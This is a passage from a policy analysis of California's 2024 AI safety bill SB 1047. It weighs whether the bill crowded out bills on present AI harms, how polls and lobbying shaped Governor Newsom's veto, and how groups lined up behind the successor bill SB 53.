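Business lobbyists also used Lofgren's letter. In August, CalChamber quoted her passage about present harms alongside its own complaints that the bill would create uncertainty for businesses and discourage open-source development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited her too in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*.

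Wiener pointed out that several companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the other AI bills on his list. Google, Meta and OpenAI, for example, lobbied against both SB 1047 and AB 2930, the main bill on AI discrimination. A company can have honest objections to both bills, but if it opposed AB 2930, it is hard to believe that it opposed SB 1047 because that bill neglected discrimination.

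The table compares what these critics wanted. Gordon is included because she shared some of their concerns, although she welcomed the bill.

| Person or group | What they wanted | View of SB 1047 in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna | A possible ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, and standards for technology that contractors adopt | Too focused on existential risk |
| Eleveld and Jaisimha | Openness about training data, and stronger enforcement | A possible foundation, but weak and a possible excuse for inaction |
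| Gordon | Laws on discrimination, disclosure and transparency, and bans on some harmful uses | Important progress |
| Lofgren | More study, federal rules, and a targeted approach to demonstrated harm | Opposed |
| Chamber of Progress | Rules for specific harms, aimed at people who misuse AI | Opposed |

Hanna and the Chamber of Progress both wanted to regulate how people use AI, but Hanna's proposals would have restricted institutions such as police departments before they hurt anyone else. The Chamber's approach would have left developers with few new duties. It would also have done little to help the man whom police wrongly arrested, since the officers were using the program as intended.

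## Did SB 1047 crowd out bills on present harms?

SB 1047 probably didn't crowd out bills on present harms, at least in the Legislature. AB 2930, California's main bill against AI discrimination, failed in the same session in which SB 1047 passed. But AB 2930 faced a much wider range of opponents than SB 1047, and similar bills stalled in 2023 and 2025. About a dozen narrower bills on present harms became law in 2024. SB 1047 got far more publicity than those bills, though nobody seems to have measured whether it drew attention away from them.

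Critics who say that SB 1047 crowded out other work could mean four different things:

- Legislative time. Lawmakers and their staff spent hours on SB 1047 that they would otherwise have spent on discrimination or surveillance.
- Lobbying effort. Advocacy groups and donors put work and money into SB 1047 that would have gone to other AI bills.
- Press coverage. Reporters wrote about SB 1047 instead of those bills.
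- Public concern. Hearing about catastrophes made people worry less about the harms AI was already causing.

All four depend on what would have happened without SB 1047, which nobody can observe. The best evidence comes from how AB 2930 failed, from similar bills in other years and, for public concern, from experiments.

### What AB 2930 would have required

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2930 on February 15, 2024, eight days after Wiener introduced SB 1047. AB 2930 covered "automated decision tools," AI systems that make important decisions about people or play a substantial part in them. Those decisions included ones about jobs, housing, loans, education and parts of the criminal justice system, according to *AB 2930* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a July 2 hearing.

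The bill worked in three steps:

1. Before offering a tool, its developer had to assess whether it might discriminate, and repeat the assessment every year. A company or agency that used the tool had to do its own assessment, unless it used the tool as intended, without substantial changes, and the developer had done its part.
2. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer could not supply the tool, or the user could not use it, until someone had reduced the risk.
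3. People had a right to know before a tool helped make a decision about them. Afterward they could get an explanation and correct wrong data. If the tool alone made the decision, they could ask for another process, where that was technically feasible.

The state's privacy agency could fine violators up to $10,000, and each day of using a tool without submitting its assessment counted as a new violation. Public prosecutors and the state's Civil Rights Department could also sue, and a court could add a penalty of $25,000 for each violation that involved discrimination. Most users with fewer than 55 employees were exempt.

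SB 1047 did not cover a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men. Under AB 2930, the vendor would have had to assess the program for this bias before selling it and fix any bias found. If the vendor sold the program anyway, and a court counted each of 40 rejected women as a separate violation, the penalty could have reached $1 million.

### How the bill failed

AB 2930 and SB 1047 reached several milestones on the same days, in opposite houses. The AB 2930 dates below come from Plural Policy's *AB 2930*, CalMatters' *AB 2930* and the Senate committee's analysis.

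| Date in 2024 | AB 2930 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Assembly passes it, 50–14 | Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| July 2 | Senate Judiciary Committee hears it | Assembly Judiciary Committee hears it |
| August 15 | Senate Appropriations Committee approves a narrower version, 4–2 | Wiener announces his last major amendments |
| August 28 | Bauer-Kahan's bill changes again | Assembly passes it |
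| August 29 | — | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes |
| August 31 | Senate shelves it | — |

Because the bills were in opposite houses, they rarely competed for time in the same committee. The main exception was the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which heard AB 2930 in April and SB 1047 in June. But its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* reports that the committee heard 80 bills at ten hearings in 2024, and that 22 of the bills it received were about AI.

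Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee, so she was well placed to notice if SB 1047 was taking time from her own bill. She voted for SB 1047 on the Assembly floor, according to CalChamber's vote record.

AB 2930's worst setback came on August 15, when the Senate Appropriations Committee limited it to employment decisions. The bill had covered ten areas of life, including jobs, schooling, health care, policing and the courts, and voting. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for an association of privacy professionals, reported that the new version also no longer applied to government bodies and removed the privacy agency's power to request assessments and the Attorney General's power to sue. The Civil Rights Department could still take violators to court.

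The committee may have narrowed the bill to reduce its expected cost, according to a Bloomberg report that Zweifel-Keegan cited. That fits the committee's job of considering what bills will cost the state, and it would explain why the committee removed government agencies from the bill's scope.

After the cut, AB 2930 would have added less to existing policy. KQED reported that two state agencies were already drafting rules expected to curb AI discrimination in employment. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill and told CalMatters she planned to introduce a stronger one the next year.

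Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the bill went to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the Legislature adjourned. Senator Thomas Umberg formally requested the move, presumably for Bauer-Kahan, who could not do so herself as an Assembly member.

SB 1047 did not take Senate time from this bill on that last day, because the Senate had finished with SB 1047 two days earlier. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) lists about 80 measures for the day, and SB 1047 is not among them. Other AI bills on the list did pass, including SB 892, on the state's purchases of automated decision systems, and SB 1120, on health insurers' use of AI.

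AB 3211, the bill on labeling AI-generated content, is more likely to have run out of time. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it, and it was on the same list, but the Senate never took it up. Its author, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, called that unfortunate and said she would try again. But the dozens of other measures contributed more to any shortage of time on August 31 than SB 1047 did.

SB 1047 could plausibly have hurt AB 2930 by making senators reluctant to cast a second difficult vote against the technology industry two days after the first. But no senator seems to have said so publicly, and AB 2930 had already lost most of its scope two weeks before.

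### Who lobbied against it

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against AB 2930, and KQED reported that nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed it. They included the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble, the biotech company Genentech and the drugmaker Pfizer. SB 1047 had far fewer opponents outside the technology industry.

This difference follows from what the bills regulated. A bank that buys its AI from someone else would have had no new duties under SB 1047 unless it did very expensive training of its own. Under AB 2930, it would have had to tell customers about the tools it used and explain the results. The Senate committee's list of 26 opponents therefore included trade groups for banks, credit unions, hospitals, mortgage lenders and insurers.

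Their arguments were about AB 2930 itself. Separate coalitions from health care, finance and insurance asked for exemptions, saying other laws already regulated them well enough. The Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill would require an assessment of "any" tool, however small the risk. Google wanted the bill to forbid only discrimination that was already illegal and warned against setting different standards for people and software. Bauer-Kahan had already met part of Google's request by changing "unjustified" to "unlawful" in the bill's definition of discrimination.

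AB 2930 had also met more resistance than SB 1047 before the fight over SB 1047 peaked. Fourteen Assembly members voted against AB 2930 in May, on the same day that only one senator voted against SB 1047.

Civil-liberties groups did not all support AB 2930 either. The ACLU's California lobbying arm and EFF registered opposition. The committee did not record their reasons. The two groups may have thought the bill too weak or disliked particular clauses. The California Nurses Association offered its support if the author removed from the bill the tools that employers use on current employees.

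There is little sign that SB 1047 took supporters away from AB 2930. Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047 and registered support for AB 2930, and it seems to be the only organization on both bills' lists of supporters. Consumer Reports, Legal Aid at Work and the Greenlining Institute, a racial justice group, supported AB 2930 but were not on SB 1047's lists, so they probably spent little effort on SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, which backed SB 1047, had not been campaigning against discrimination.

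Encode Justice fits the crowding-out claim better than SB 1047's other two sponsors do. It began with a campaign against biased algorithms in bail decisions, but in 2024 it sponsored SB 1047 and was not on the committee's list for AB 2930. Its staff might have worked on discrimination that year if they had not been working on catastrophic risks. But one youth group's support would not have outweighed the opposition to AB 2930 from banks, hospitals and insurers.

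AB 2930 had no outside sponsor. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2930* (2024) calls it "author-sponsored," meaning Bauer-Kahan brought it herself. Three organizations helped run SB 1047's campaign. That difference may have put AB 2930 at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show that those organizations would have helped AB 2930 if SB 1047 hadn't existed.

SB 1047 may even have helped AB 2930 slightly by giving several of its large opponents a second bill to fight. Nobody seems to have published figures on how those opponents divided their time or money between the two.

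No one seems to have published an account blaming SB 1047 for AB 2930's failure. KQED didn't blame it in its report, and neither did Bauer-Kahan or TechEquity's Samantha Gordon in the comments KQED carried. Law professor Veena Dubal blamed the power of technology companies.

### What happened to the other bills of 2024

SB 1047 did not stop lawmakers from passing other AI bills. The table shows ten that dealt with present harms or with openness about AI. The descriptions and most of the outcomes come from the Assembly privacy committee's summary.

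| Bill | What it did or would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 942 | Makes developers mark AI-generated content and offer a tool to detect it | Signed |
| AB 2013 | Makes developers of generative AI publish information about training data | Signed |
| SB 896 | Makes state agencies tell people when generative AI writes certain messages to them | Signed |
| SB 1120 | Requires a licensed professional, not software, to decide whether care is medically necessary | Signed |
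| AB 3030 | Requires disclaimers on some AI-written messages to patients | Signed |
| SB 926 | Makes it a crime to create and share harmful sexual deepfakes of real people | Signed |
| AB 2355 | Requires disclaimers on political committees' AI-made advertisements | Signed |
| SB 892 | Set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems | Vetoed |
| AB 2930 | Required tests for discrimination by automated decision tools | Died in the Senate |
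| AB 3211 | Required labels on AI-generated content | Died in the Senate |

Newsom also signed the two bills on digital replicas of performers, along with others on child sexual abuse images and artificial voices in automated phone calls. SB 896 addressed both kinds of danger. Besides the disclosures, it required the state's emergency office to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure.

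Newsom vetoed both SB 1047 and SB 892, which Gordon had welcomed alongside it. A business coalition had requested the SB 892 veto in a September 11 letter, reproduced in *CA SB 892 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) by CCIA, a technology trade group. The coalition argued that the bill would ban all purchases of automated decision systems from 2027 until the state had finished its new rules. On September 20, Newsom wrote in *SB 892 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill would disrupt work his administration had already begun, delay projects and add costs that the state budget did not cover. He did not mention SB 1047.

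Most of the bills that became law required disclosure or dealt with a specific abuse. AB 2930, SB 892 and SB 1047 were broader, and all three failed. Cost, scope and business opposition explain this record better than a preference for future harms over present ones. SB 1120 also fits this explanation, since it put a firm limit on automated decisions but only in one industry.

Someone who believes SB 1047 crowded out other bills could reply that it used up the effort needed for one large, difficult bill on present harms, while easier ones still passed. The record for 2024 can't rule that out.

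### Similar bills in other years

Bills similar to AB 2930 mostly did no better in years without SB 1047, which suggests that SB 1047 was not what stopped it. Bauer-Kahan had introduced a nearly identical bill, AB 331, in 2023. It died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee before SB 1047 existed. AB 2930 got further than that, in the same year as SB 1047.

She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which would have required developers and users of automated decision systems to test them, tell people about them and explain the results. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reported in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that the bill passed the Assembly on June 3 and that EPIC had joined a coalition of 48 organizations in support. That was much more organized backing than AB 2930 had in July 2024.

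AB 1018 stalled anyway. It passed two Senate committees, but on September 12, the day before the session ended, Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill, so it could return in 2026. CalMatters reported that the delay would allow more talks with Newsom and more than 70 opponents. According to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025), technology industry concerns had helped stop it. Its outcome in 2026 is unconfirmed.

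SB 7, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, got further. Its supporters called it the "No Robo Bosses Act" because it would have stopped employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or fire people. The Legislature passed it in September 2025, but Newsom vetoed it on October 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). HR Dive reported that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" and restrictions he thought too broad. He also expected regulations from the state's privacy agency to deal with some of the same problems. CalChamber (2025) thanked him for listening to a broad coalition of opponents.

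A new version became law in 2026. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, described what this bill, SB 947, would require:

- An employer may not rely only on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker.
- An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person confirm its output, tell the worker afterward and describe the data it used if the worker asks.
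- An employer may not use a system to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punish them for it.

SB 7 had required advance notice, so the change to notice afterward may have answered part of Newsom's complaint. Newsom signed the new bill at the end of September. *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (Maxwell, 2026) described it as the first state ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

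Other workplace laws came with it. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, listed a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms, a ban on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions, and a law keeping clinical decisions with licensed health workers. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, judged that unions had won most of what they wanted.

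The Transparency Coalition's founders had feared that lawmakers would do nothing more about AI once they had passed a law like SB 1047. In California, at least, lawmakers remained interested in present harms after Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill on catastrophic risk, SB 53, in 2025. The Legislature passed a large set of AI bills the following year.

This comparison can't show why AB 2930 failed. It covers only a handful of bills, which differed in wording, supporters and opponents. Lawmakers were also considering SB 53 in 2025, so that year doesn't show what happens when no bill on catastrophic risk is under discussion. By 2026, more employers were using AI and unions had made it a priority, either of which could explain the new laws. The comparison does show that bills like AB 2930 had trouble passing with or without SB 1047.

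### Publicity and money

The claim is strongest on publicity. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in August 2024 that "far more policy attention" had gone to SB 1047 than to AB 2930, and KQED called the narrower AI bills "significantly less publicized." These are impressions from people who followed the bills closely, and they are consistent with Alex Hanna's complaint that SB 1047 had made the most noise.

But unequal coverage does not by itself show that SB 1047 crowded out other bills. Without SB 1047, an editor might have run a story about AB 2930, or one about housing or wildfires. The coverage may also have helped the other bills. KQED's article discussed SB 1047 alongside AB 2930, SB 892, AB 3211 and several bills on deepfakes, so readers interested in SB 1047 could learn about the others. Testing the crowding-out claim would require counting stories about each bill over several years, and no such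 count seems to exist.

There is a little more evidence about money, though most of it predates SB 1047. If worry about extinction was drawing donors away from present harms, groups such as DAIR, where Hanna works, should have found it harder to raise funds after the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years. In August 2023, it gave another $1.1 million for two years, which is more per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

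Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these figures might miss a slower change. They also don't show what the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Much of the funding for SB 1047's safety-focused sponsor came from donors particularly interested in catastrophic risk, who would not necessarily have paid for a campaign about hiring software.

### Do stories about extinction make people care less about present harms?

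Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

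Hoes and Gilardi put participants into four groups. The first read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short introduction. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT rewrote in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years and how serious they would be.

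The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with reading nothing. The last column uses the researchers' corrected results, because they tested dozens of hypotheses and some effects would look real by chance.

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Clear effect after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
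| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would be serious (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

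The main exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which the distraction claim would predict. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the third result is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The question format may also have affected people's answers, because those in the second experiment rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all.

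The experiments have two larger limits as evidence about SB 1047. Reading five headlines once is very different from following a debate for months. Survey participants can also rate every danger highly, while a legislator with limited time has to choose which bill to work on. In a statement published by the University of Zurich, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems."

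Other researchers still think distraction is possible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, calls the question contested. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Their argument doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments, because a government office could neglect bias even if the public stayed worried about it. The review notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

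Warnings of extinction may also not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organizations, argued that such warnings had not produced lasting public action. They found that concern rose more in response to messages about closer problems, such as jobs and mental health. If they are right, campaigns about extinction are unlikely to have replaced public concern about present harms, though campaigners might still have done more good by talking about those problems.

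*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is a philosophical paper that analyzes the distraction argument step by step. In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk attracts hype and investment, which then draw attention from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, in which ChatGPT caused the investment and the investment caused more worry about existential risk. But it accepts that some distraction could occur if people talk very abstractly, discuss only future systems and openly play down current harms.

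SB 1047's supporters talked mostly about future systems, since no existing model was large enough for the bill to cover. But they were fairly concrete about the dangers and generally didn't play down present harms. Wiener said he supported AB 2930.

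## What part did the division play in the veto?

The split between safety-focused and harms-focused groups probably had little effect on the veto. Newsom's veto message included some points that harms-focused critics had made, but it was closer to what business groups had told him. Technology companies, investors and senior Democrats pressed him hardest, and he had already shown doubts about the bill in the spring.

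### The contest for Newsom's signature

Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto SB 1047, but opponents began asking for a veto before it had passed. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the U.S. House, led by Zoe Lofgren, sent him a letter. In the letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024), they repeated Lofgren's complaint that the bill neglected present harms, or "demonstrable AI risks," and warned that it would endanger the state's economy "with very little public safety benefit." Wiener announced his last major amendments the same day, so the signers had probably not taken them into account.

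Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill the next day. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful," according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Garrison Lovely, who sympathized with the bill, wrote in The American Prospect that she had apparently never opposed a fellow Democrat's state legislation while in Congress. Politico reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, which was a possible motive. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections."

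Business groups sent their own requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote on August 22 that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. On August 30, SIIA (2024), a software trade group, joined a consumer technology group in warning of damage to innovation, the economy and national security. CalChamber's coalition wrote a week later. Some companies also hired people with access to the governor. Lovely reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended during the pandemic. Y Combinator also hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom.

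Some nonprofits also opposed the bill. Roll Call counted Mozilla among the opponents, though Mozilla's August letter had asked for changes, not a veto. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, said it favored AI regulation but thought this bill would shut out people who build on open models.

The bill also had famous supporters. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it, according to MPR News (2024), and SAG-AFTRA and the Hollywood artists also sent letters. Elon Musk endorsed the bill even though it would have regulated his AI company. Anthropic, which had won some of the August amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs." The Los Angeles Times editorial board also backed it.

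Newsom strongly hinted at his decision on September 17 at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. He said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and that some other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). The law firm Covington & Burling quoted him as worrying about a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community." He recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) that he had watched two AI experts argue backstage over whether he should sign.

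### What the polls measured

Both sides told Newsom that the public agreed with them. Support in the polls they cited ranged from 28 to 78 percent, mainly because the pollsters described the bill so differently.

| Poll in 2024 | Who paid for or promoted it | Support | Oppose | Arguments in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 77% | Not given | Supporters' |
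| AIPI, July | AIPI, a group that favors regulation | 59% | 20% | Both sides' |
| Bold Decision, August | Promoted by CalChamber | 28% | 46% | Opponents' |
| YouGov, September (national) | Economic Security Project Action | 78% | 12% | Supporters' |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, September | A supporter and a critic together | 62% | 25% | Both sides' |

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described a proposal to make companies test their most powerful systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could shut down the power grid or help create biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards." The question mentioned no costs or objections. The national YouGov poll in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) used almost the same description.

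The YouGov poll also asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, and 80 percent said he should sign. Its sponsor put that figure in the headline of *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But this question had no "not sure" option, which 10 percent had chosen on the previous question.

The Bold Decision poll left out the dangers. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) told voters that the bill would set up a new state agency, could make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats," and might drive jobs out of California. Mentioning an agency was partly fair, because Wiener did not drop the Frontier Model Division until three days after the poll ended. Mentioning small startups was misleading, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener said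 the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring," while CalChamber told Lovely that it came from the bill's language.

The July poll, AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), gave arguments for and against the bill. AIPI's *Poll*, from early August, found 65 percent in favor and 25 percent against. Critics still distrusted AIPI's wording, so its director wrote the September questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the questions described the new state board, the audits and the possible harm to open-source AI, as well as the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is the best of the five polls because each side had a chance to object to the wording.

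Ball and AIPI also asked about the argument that lawmakers should focus on current harms. Twenty-eight percent agreed with the bill's opponents and 54 percent with its supporters. But the question combined this argument with two others, that the bill would concentrate power in the industry and that long-term risks were a federal matter, so the result doesn't show how many people found the argument about current harms convincing.

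Wording mattered just as much when pollsters asked whether the state should act at all. Bold Decision found that voters preferred federal to state AI policy by 51 to 25 percent. When AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead and 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

On balance, the polls suggest that most Californians liked the idea of the bill once someone explained it, but they don't show that many voters would have punished Newsom for a veto. AIPI itself said that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues.

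### What Newsom wrote

In his September 29 message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted," and that the state might need to act without Congress. He objected mainly to how SB 1047 decided which models to regulate.

Newsom thought the bill could give people "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. For example, SB 1047 would not have covered a model that cost $5 million and was trained to design viruses.

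Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system was used in "high-risk environments," made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was misleading. If an airline used a frontier model to answer customers' questions, the new duties would have fallen on the model's developer, not the airline, because the same model might also help someone plan an attack.

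Governor Gavin Newsom thought the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, which seems to mean evidence about how its capabilities were developing. He also worried about holding back innovation, and noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The table compares these reasons with what others had already said about the bill.

| Newsom's reason | Critics focused on present harms | Business groups |
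|---|---|---|
| Smaller models can be dangerous too | Hanna wanted limits on facial recognition, which is usually much smaller | CalChamber said cheaper models would go "unchecked" |
| The public might feel falsely secure | The Transparency Coalition's founders feared that lawmakers would think the problem was solved | — |
| The bill ignored how people use AI | Hanna wanted rules for police and government contractors | CalChamber wanted rules for uses, not for the technology |
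| It needed better evidence | EFF thought long-term catastrophes drew attention from existing harms | CalChamber said the threats did not appear imminent |
| It might hold back innovation | EFF feared that only the richest companies could comply | Almost all of them said this |

The closest match to Newsom's reasons for the veto is a September 6 letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that judging models by size made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow." Newsom argued both points three weeks later, though he may have reached them on his own. He rejected another of the coalition's main arguments, that these were global issues for the federal government to handle.

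### Did the present-harms argument persuade him?

The best evidence that the division played a part in the veto is Newsom's own language. At Dreamforce he contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, as the House Democrats had, and in the veto message he praised bills on "specific, known risks." He signed 17 AI bills that year. One of them, SB 1120, dealt with health insurers' use of AI, the kind of high-risk use he said SB 1047 overlooked.

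But Newsom did not mention discrimination or facial recognition, Hanna's main concerns, in his veto message. Nine days earlier he had vetoed SB 892, a bill on the state's purchases of automated decision systems. The day before the SB 1047 veto, he announced that he had vetoed a Teamsters-backed bill on driverless trucks. In 2025 he also vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill. He had separate objections to these bills, but someone who mainly wanted to protect people from automated decisions would probably have signed more of them.

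Newsom also rejected the idea behind much of the harms-focused criticism, that catastrophic risk was a distraction. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who said there was "no problem here to solve."

### Was it cover for another reason?

Many of the bill's supporters doubted Newsom's stated objection that it left out small models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the bill in his newsletter, thezvi, thought Newsom would obviously not have been more likely to sign a bill that covered them. Less than two weeks before the veto, Newsom had been worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers.

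Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, went further and wrote that probably nobody actually held the opinion Newsom gave. CalChamber had at least expressed it, though it wanted a veto rather than a wider bill. The post also claimed that Newsom had signed less important AI bills to appear tough. Its sources had just lost the fight over the bill and offered no direct evidence of his motives.

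Wiener made a better argument when he told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the Legislature. If Newsom's main concern had been that SB 1047 covered too few models, he could have asked for a broader bill then.

The two objections may still be compatible. Someone who wants to regulate uses of AI could think that a size threshold burdens harmless uses of large models and misses dangerous uses of small ones. But rules on use, like the free-market groups' plan to punish misuse, would do little about the catastrophes that Newsom said he took seriously.

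Newsom was also open about his economic concerns. He had said at Dreamforce that California dominated the industry and that he didn't want to lose that, and he mentioned innovation again in the veto message. So the present-harms language may have made the veto easier to defend, but he wasn't using it to hide another reason.

### How much did industry and party pressure matter?

Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024) called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition, especially from an industry that so strongly affects the state's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for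 someone considering a run for president.

Some of those donors had helped Newsom before. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. They included Ron Conway, who fought SB 1047. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in Transformer, a publication that backed the bill, attributed the veto to donors and presidential ambition. It had no direct evidence of what Newsom was thinking either.

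Pelosi is close to Newsom, and she praised him publicly less than an hour after the veto. But neither has described any private conversation about the bill, so her influence on him is hard to judge.

Evidence also suggests that Newsom did not simply follow the industry's wishes. That year he signed a bill limiting "addictive" social media feeds for children, although Chamber of Progress and NetChoice opposed it. His spokesman told Politico that Newsom rejected the idea that he had to be the industry's friend or enemy.

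Newsom's own views probably mattered as much as the pressure. When asked about SB 1047 in May, he avoided taking a side and warned against overdoing regulation, KQED reported. That was three months before the House Democrats and Pelosi spoke out. He had long admired the technology industry and had written a book about using its methods in government. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, suggested another possibility, that people in Sacramento could not predict the bill's effects and chose the option that seemed safer.

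Unity among civil-society groups probably would not have changed Governor Newsom's decision. He already feared overregulation, and donors, companies and leaders of his party were telling him they feared it too. Unity would have taken away one of the opponents' arguments, but they could still have argued that the bill would hurt the economy and open models, and that regulation should be left to the federal government.

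### How the losing side responded

The three sponsors responded to the veto in a joint release with Wiener, each speaking mainly about the concern that had brought their group to the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety," because catastrophic threats could appear quickly. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" and its wish to keep making large profits with little regulation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said young people should not have to inherit a world "bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way."

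Nunes, the president of the National Organization for Women, was harsher, writing that Newsom had sided with "unregulated Big Tech" and that this was "not the action of a progressive leader." Neither Nunes nor the sponsors blamed the groups that had wanted lawmakers to put discrimination or surveillance first.

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd." But he said he looked forward to working with the experts Newsom had chosen to help draft new AI safeguards.

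Olle was more skeptical of that group because one of its leaders, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and had her own AI startup. Olle told Politico it was "ironic" to give the job to outspoken opponents of the bill. Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts who were building AI, and that Big Tech's leaders had the same conflict of interest and the most influence.

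## Did the successor bill, SB 53, bring the groups together?

SB 53 brought many of the groups together, but its lists of supporters do not include some important ones: EFF, SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Oakland Privacy, which had asked for changes to SB 1047, supported SB 53 outright, as did the Transparency Coalition, TechEquity Action and at least ten children's, parents' and youth groups. SB 53 still dealt only with catastrophes, so the harms-focused groups that joined won no new protection against discrimination or surveillance.

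### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

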